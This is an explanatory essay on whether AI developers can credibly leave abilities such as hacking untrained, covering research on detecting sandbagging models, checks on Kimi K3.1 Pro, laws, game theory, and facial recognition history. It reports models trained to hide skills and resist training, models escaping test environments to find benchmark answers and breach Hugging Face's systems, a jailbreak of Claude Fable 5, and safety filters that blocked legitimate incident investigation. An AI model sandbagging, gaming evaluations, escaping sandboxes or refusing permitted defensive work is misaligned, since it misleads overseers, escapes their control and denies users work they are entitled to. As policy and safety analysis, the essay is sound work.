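A model is sandbagging when it performs below its real ability on a test. A dishonest developer might train it to do so. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions from inspectors. A model might also sandbag to serve its own goals. Or it might happen by accident, if a developer uses a shallow unlearning method and wrongly believes it has removed the ability.

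Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability. Each model answered well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Since the researchers knew the password, they could measure the real ability and then test how much of it they could recover without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden skill on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each short answer teaches the model less. Examples with many mistakes recovered less of the skill, no matter how many the researchers used.

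Outsiders can test for this by fine-tuning the model on a few worked solutions. If its score jumps, the model probably had the ability already, and if the score barely moves, the ability is more likely to be missing. But Greenblatt and colleagues caution that with an ordinary model, it can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning has revealed a skill or taught it again.

The UK institute and its partners tried such methods under more realistic conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were hiding ability.

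The second team first spent 160 hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and labeling all three honest ones as sandbagging. It then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

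Fine-tuning exposed one of the two sandbagging models. The other hid its skill only on a hacking test, which the team ran out of time to train on. Training on other tasks revealed nothing, so testers need to guess which ability a model is hiding. In a later analysis, one worked example raised this model's hacking score by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. An honest model also gained 10 points on a science exam. Taylor and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

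An overestimate could make an honest company look dishonest. That is a serious problem when checking whether the developer told the truth, but it may not matter much when judging danger, since an attacker could use the same fine-tuning. The experiment was also small, with a single team of testers, so it can't give a general error rate.

Reinforcement learning is a less dependable test than fine-tuning on worked examples. It strengthens a model's successful attempts, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never makes one. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid good attempts at biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models resisted reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on worked examples quickly restored the skill. However, testers may have no good examples for a truly dangerous task, and may not want to write any.

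Methods that read or adjust a model's internal activity need fewer resources, but so far they work in too few settings. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports an adjustment that worked as well as fine-tuning on password-locked models. It did not carry over between models trained to hide an ability and models told to hide it, so a tester would have to know how the ability was hidden. The overview in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) similarly notes that detectors that look for signs of deception behave differently from one model to another.

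Fine-tuning a model or adjusting its internals requires the weights or special access from the developer, so outsiders can examine an open-weight model much more closely than a private one.

### Keeping to the choice

Outsiders can only compare what a developer promised with what it releases, by running the same tests on each new model. Testing today's model can't show what the developer will do with the next one. When Opus 5.5 came out, for example, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the company had kept its policy of not training on hacking. A promise would be easier to check if the developer specified the capability, the test and the highest acceptable score, and agreed to announce any change.

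### What outsiders can check about Kimi K3.1 Pro

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro have been public since 4 November, but outsiders still can't check what "cyber-related" data Moonshot removed from its training. The term presumably covers articles on how to exploit a flaw, but it may or may not cover a lesson on fixing memory errors or a course on cryptography. Moonshot could make its claim more useful by publishing the rule it applied and the share of the data it removed.

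It is also unclear how early in training Moonshot began removing data. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with more post-training, whereas Maier reports that Moonshot removed mid-training data too. If Moonshot started from the finished K3 and filtered only newer material, the model would have kept whatever security knowledge K3 already had. With the weights, outsiders could test whether the model predicts particular security articles unusually well. That might show that the model was trained on them, but it wouldn't show at which stage.

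The model's hacking ability is easier to check. Anyone with enough hardware can now run K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench and compare its score with K3's from July, though nobody appears to have published such a score by early December. The independent result published so far concerns refusals and doesn't show how well the model can hack. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model refuses nearly all direct requests for harmful help but that users can get around these refusals.

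The public therefore has only the results of Moonshot's own unpublished exploit test, on which the filtered build scored 81.0% and the unfiltered one 90.5%. The percentages suggest that the test may be small. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on it. These three scores and K3's 33.3% match 17, 19, 18 and 7 tasks out of 21. If each score is the share of tasks solved and the test has fewer than 200 tasks, the total must be a multiple of 21. With 21 tasks, the filtered build would have solved just two fewer than the unfiltered one, which could easily be luck. With 84, it would have solved eight fewer, and chance would still be a possible explanation.

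Outsiders would also want to know whether the model could use the internet during the test, since its flaws were already public. In August, K3 had escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online.

Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, gave outsiders more to check. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published its model's scores on two named tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model. Z.ai didn't claim to have left hacking untrained, but the same arrangement would suit a company that did make that claim.

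Outsiders can also begin to test whether K3.1 Pro has hidden hacking skill by fine-tuning it on a few worked exploits, but the equipment needed is a serious obstacle. A model the size of K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per weight, and fine-tuning it needs more memory than running it. Testers also need the unfiltered build to judge how much of the missing skill has returned. Moonshot has good reason not to publish that build, but it could let a government institute test both builds in private. K3.1 Pro already scores so high that it has little hidden skill left to find.

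Moonshot has stated a principle for its next version but not a fixed limit. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company wants to avoid publishing any model that would be better at hacking than every existing one. As the best private models improve, Moonshot could therefore release models that are steadily better at hacking. It could even stop filtering its data without breaking the principle, as long as another company's model was still better at hacking.

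### What the law requires

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted rules for developers of the most advanced models. None specifically requires a developer to disclose or keep to a decision not to train an ability. The rules could still make it riskier for a developer to make such a promise falsely or to abandon it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks and how outside evaluators were involved. If a company's framework said "we remove weapons chemistry from our training data", the company would have to remove it. If it later dropped the policy, it would have to publish the revised framework and explain the change within 30 days. But the law doesn't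 require companies to include such a promise.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. The protection may be more useful, since employees can see training data that outsiders can't. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so these provisions would seldom cover a promise not to improve voice cloning or photo geolocation.

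New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. If a capability that the developer had promised to leave alone improved, that would not normally count as an incident unless it led to harm or a serious loss of control.

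Illinois's SB 315 may eventually help outsiders check that a capability was left alone. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers. This is the first such requirement in a US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to training records could check whether a company had filtered its data. How much this helps will depend on which records auditors can see and whether the company has made a specific promise for them to check.

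The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary covers what went into the model, so it is a poor guide to what the developer removed. Developers of the most capable models can also sign the safety chapter of the accompanying voluntary code of practice. Those who sign agree to assess four risks, including hacking and harmful manipulation, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The code lists filtering training data as one possible precaution but doesn't require it. A developer that relied on filtering would have to describe it in the report, but the public may see only a summary of that report.

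## Does restraint last when competitors do not share it?

The law rarely requires a developer to hold back a capability, so most of these choices last only as long as the developer is willing to accept the disadvantage, much of which comes from competitors. OpenAI kept Voice Engine from the public while ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning, and OpenAI now sells custom voices to approved customers. The students who built PIGEON kept their model private, but they weren't selling a product, so they didn't risk losing customers.

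### A two-developer game

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a simple model of the pressure. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to hold back on a capability or optimize it. The numbers are illustrative and represent how well each developer does overall, counting profit, customers and reputation.

| | B holds back | B optimizes |
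|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 12 |
| **A optimizes** | A gets 12, B gets 6 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 10 points by holding back too and 12 by optimizing. If B optimizes, A gets 6 by holding back and 8 by optimizing. Whatever B does, A gains 2 points by optimizing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore optimize and get 8 each, although they would have gotten 10 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen without either developer being reckless, since both could prefer that nobody optimized the capability.

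If any developer that optimizes loses 3 points to lawsuits, regulation or lost trust, optimizing alone brings 9 points instead of 12, and if both optimize they get 5 each. Holding back is then better by 1 point, whether the other developer holds back (10 against 9) or optimizes (6 against 5). Any penalty above 2 points would have the same effect, because optimizing gains only 2 points. Restraint is therefore stable when a developer gains little from optimizing the metric or faces a large enough penalty for doing so.

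Real developers face the choice again with every new model, which could help restraint last. Each might hold back for as long as the other does, and optimize from then on if the other starts optimizing. In the original game, a developer that optimizes first gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, compared with continued restraint, so holding back is worthwhile if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But A has to notice when B starts optimizing, and developers mostly keep their training data secret. Even if A sees B's hacking score rise, the cause could be spillover from training on ordinary coding tasks.

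The game also leaves out the people the capability would harm. A stalker's victim is neither A nor B, so the harm affects the developers' choice only if a court, a regulator or an angry public penalizes them for it.

### Facial recognition since 2018

Facial recognition is the longest-running case of large companies declining to sell something they could build. The software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from known faces. In 2018, Google announced that its cloud business would not offer general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions", according to Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges*. The company acknowledged that the technology can help find missing people, and noted that some other companies had chosen differently.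 Google earns most of its money from advertising, so giving up one cloud service was probably not a great sacrifice.

In June 2020, Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition service, Rekognition, to the police for a year, Fortune (2020) reported. Activists and researchers had warned that such software made more mistakes with women and people of colour, and that police might use it to target Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Amazon made the decision soon after a police officer murdered George Floyd, when protests against the police were at their height. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition the same month. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until the United States had a federal law on it, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune.

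Amazon had hoped that a year would give Congress time to write rules. Congress didn't pass any, and in May 2021 the company extended its ban on police use of Rekognition indefinitely without explaining why, Computer Weekly reports. From the start, Amazon let groups such as Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse, keep using the service, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police*. Amazon has also defended selling it to the FBI, so the ban doesn't cover all law enforcement. Rekognition remains on sale. Two of its features close to new customers from April 2026 and the others stay available, according to *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, a notice from Amazon's cloud division.

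These companies limited who could buy facial recognition but did not promise to make it less accurate. If anything, the complaint about bias gave them a reason to improve its accuracy. Researchers showed that Rekognition performed poorly at identifying the sex of people with darker skin, a finding Amazon disputed, and the obvious remedy was a more accurate system. The record is therefore better evidence of how long limits on access last than of how long a developer will leave an ability weak.

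Amazon's ban on police use of its facial recognition software does fit the game. In June 2020, selling to the police suddenly made the public trust a company much less. The police were only one group of customers, so Amazon could stop selling to them and keep the product. The ban has outlasted the protests by years, which suggests that the sales were not worth reopening the question.

Meta's record shows that a company may reconsider its restraint when the ability becomes more valuable. In 2021, Meta closed the system that recognised people in photographs on Facebook. It now sells glasses with a built-in camera, and telling wearers who is in front of them would be a striking feature. In June 2026, WIRED reported finding code for such a feature, called NameTag, in the glasses' companion app. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports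 that Meta had apparently not switched the feature on and said it was only exploring the technology, although WIRED traced the main components back to January.

Constantin (2026) reports, in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, that the software was on 50 million phones and that Meta removed it one day after WIRED discovered it. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *VICTORY*, a post for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, credit public outcry for the removal. But the outcry did not make Meta abandon the idea. The following month, its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was still considering several uses for face recognition, including helping people with poor sight, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*.

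### Rules that refer to rivals

Some developers' safety rules take competitors' actions into account. In an April 2025 revision of its rules, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks and wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions in its announcement, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

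Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. But there is a reasonable case for it. If a competitor offers a dangerous ability with no safeguards, OpenAI's strict safeguards may do little more than send users there. The promise to announce any change is useful because a company under pressure might otherwise relax its rules quietly.

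But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold. It says that, under the framework, its leadership approves or rejects its safety advisers' recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework also requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the competitor, but if the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that condition with rather weak ones. It would then have to rely on its own estimate of overall risk to avoid weakening its safeguards too much.

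The clause resembles the strategy from the repeated game, in which a developer holds back only while the other does. It might discourage a competitor from releasing a dangerous system, but only if that competitor wanted OpenAI to stay cautious. The clause applies to safeguards, such as filters and access controls, so it would not commit OpenAI to leaving any ability weak even if every competitor behaved well.

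Moonshot's rule for Kimi K3.1 Pro concerns hacking ability itself. The company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier reports that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than proprietary models that have been publicly available for at least three months. The company also argues that hacking ability should spread gradually so that defenders, such as teams checking old software that seldom gets a security review, benefit too.

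This limit rises with the best private models, so it restricts some developers more than others. A developer with the world's best model would have to hold its open release back to the level of another developer's model, while one that is usually a little behind may seldom have to hold anything back.

Moonshot's commitment has also done little to hurt its competitiveness so far. Constantin reports that even with the security material removed, K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 7.5 points on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. Coding skill attracts customers, and few of them would have picked Kimi for its score on writing exploits. In the game, restraint lasts under conditions like these. A filter that lowered Moonshot's coding score by ten points would be a much harder test of its commitment.

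### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Moonshot's rule and OpenAI's condition about overall risk both depend on an argument from marginal risk, the harm that one release adds to what would have happened anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm if it is not

On this argument, a very capable model may be safe to publish if attackers can already get an equally capable one. Withholding it would then deprive defenders of a tool without taking anything from attackers. This reasoning is hard to fault when applied to a single decision. For example, Meta's refusal to release Voicebox did little to protect the public once anyone could download F5-TTS.

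How much K3.1 Pro adds depends heavily on which models count as already available. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the best earlier score it reports for an open model is 85.7%, for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The unfiltered build of K3.1 Pro would have raised that by 4.8 points, though the test may be so small that 4.8 points is a single task. The filtered build scored 81.0%, so it adds nothing by this measure. Compared with Kimi K3, which Moonshot had published three months earlier, the filtered build adds 47.7 points.

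Safeguards also complicate comparisons between open and private models, such as Moonshot's. TechInformed notes that when the British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, they switched off the safeguards on the American models. The public versions have them on, so most people can't use those models' full hacking ability. The institutes found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. A somewhat weaker open model with no working filter could therefore give an ordinary attacker more help than a stronger private one does.

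Moonshot's three months may give defenders useful time to find and repair flaws using the private models first. But the two kinds of release still differ, because only a private model's developer can step in later if people misuse it.

The more basic reply is that every release changes what counts as already available. If all developers followed a rule that a new open model may add at most 5 points to the best existing score, ten releases could still raise that score by 50 points. Each developer would have been right that its own release made little difference.

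Open models improved faster than that in 2026. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 24%, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described as a new high for open-weight models. K3 had completed only a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test. By October, a developer using that test could cite DeepSeek's score as the norm.

Marginal-risk reasoning can recreate the prisoner's dilemma. Once B has published, A's release seems to add little harm, and B may have reasoned the same way about A. A limit fixed in advance, such as a maximum score on a named test, would not rise with each release, but it would become steadily harder to keep as other developers passed it. A company that kept to it alone might lose users and achieve nothing else. Marginal-risk reasoning is therefore a fair defence of one developer's choice but a poor way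 for a whole industry to decide how much hacking ability to give away.

### The cost to defenders

Holding back an ability can also hurt people with good reasons to want it, and they may go to a competitor. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. It got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the attackers were two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. They had escaped from a test environment and were looking for information to help them pass OpenAI's evaluations.

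Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to investigate an attack, working from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Staff first sent the material to leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model itself also meant that no stolen credentials left its systems.

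Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the choice of a Chinese model got even more attention than the attack. That was good publicity for Z.ai and bad publicity for whichever American company had turned Hugging Face away. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents the episode as evidence that excessive safeguards can hurt defenders. Hugging Face was more careful, saying that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models and advising other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

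The commercial models had the ability and refused to use it, so the incident is evidence about the drawbacks of filters. It may even favour leaving an ability unoptimized, because GLM-5.2 was a weak hacker compared with the leading American models and was still good enough to reconstruct the attack. Reading logs and working out which credentials an intruder touched apparently doesn't require great skill at writing exploits. A model that was mediocre at exploitation but answered questions about it might have served Hugging Face better than an excellent one whose filter blocked them.

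This is one incident, and other defensive work is more demanding. A security team deciding which of a hundred flaws to repair first may want a model that can show which ones an attacker could use. Approved access can meet some of that need, but a company under attack has little time to apply for it.

### When governments make a capability costly

The 3-point penalty in the game could come from a government. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and gained access to the hacking ability of Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions. The US government then temporarily imposed export controls on both, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the order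 to 12 June and reports that it forced Anthropic to withdraw the models, which returned on 1 July. The government also told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first.

Anthropic lost the use of its two best products for 19 days because Fable 5 was good at hacking and its filter could be broken. If the model had been poor at hacking, a jailbreak would have exposed little and the government would have had less reason to act. This gives developers a commercial reason to leave the ability weak, and it may be a stronger reason than the threat of a lawsuit over some future attack.

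Developers could also respond by building better filters and leaving the ability as it is. Anthropic's later models suggest the controls did not lead to lasting restraint. The company had probably decided before the controls not to have Opus 5 practice hacking, and by September Opus 5.5 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5.1. A penalty may be too small to produce lasting restraint if it lasts less than three weeks and a developer can avoid it next time with a stronger filter.

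A national penalty also applies to only some of the competitors. If A loses 3 points for optimizing and B loses nothing, A holds back and B optimizes, leaving A with 6 and B with 12. A would have had 8 without the penalty, so it has good reason to lobby against the rule. American officials heard a version of this argument in July. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about two weeks after Anthropic's models returned, and analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027. But the institutes' assessment published by NIST found that K3 was still significantly behind the leading models in hacking, the ability that had prompted the controls, so the controls had not given Moonshot the lead in that area.

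China may soon impose penalties of its own. In October 2026, it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, AsiaOne reports. Moonshot announced its cut to Kimi's hacking skills about a week later, though that may be a coincidence. It is unclear whether the draft would cover general models with open weights. If it did, developers in both countries would face a penalty for optimizing the same ability, and restraint by one would depend less on the goodwill of the other. However, the restriction on flaw-finding tools would also affect defenders abroad, who use them to repair their own software.
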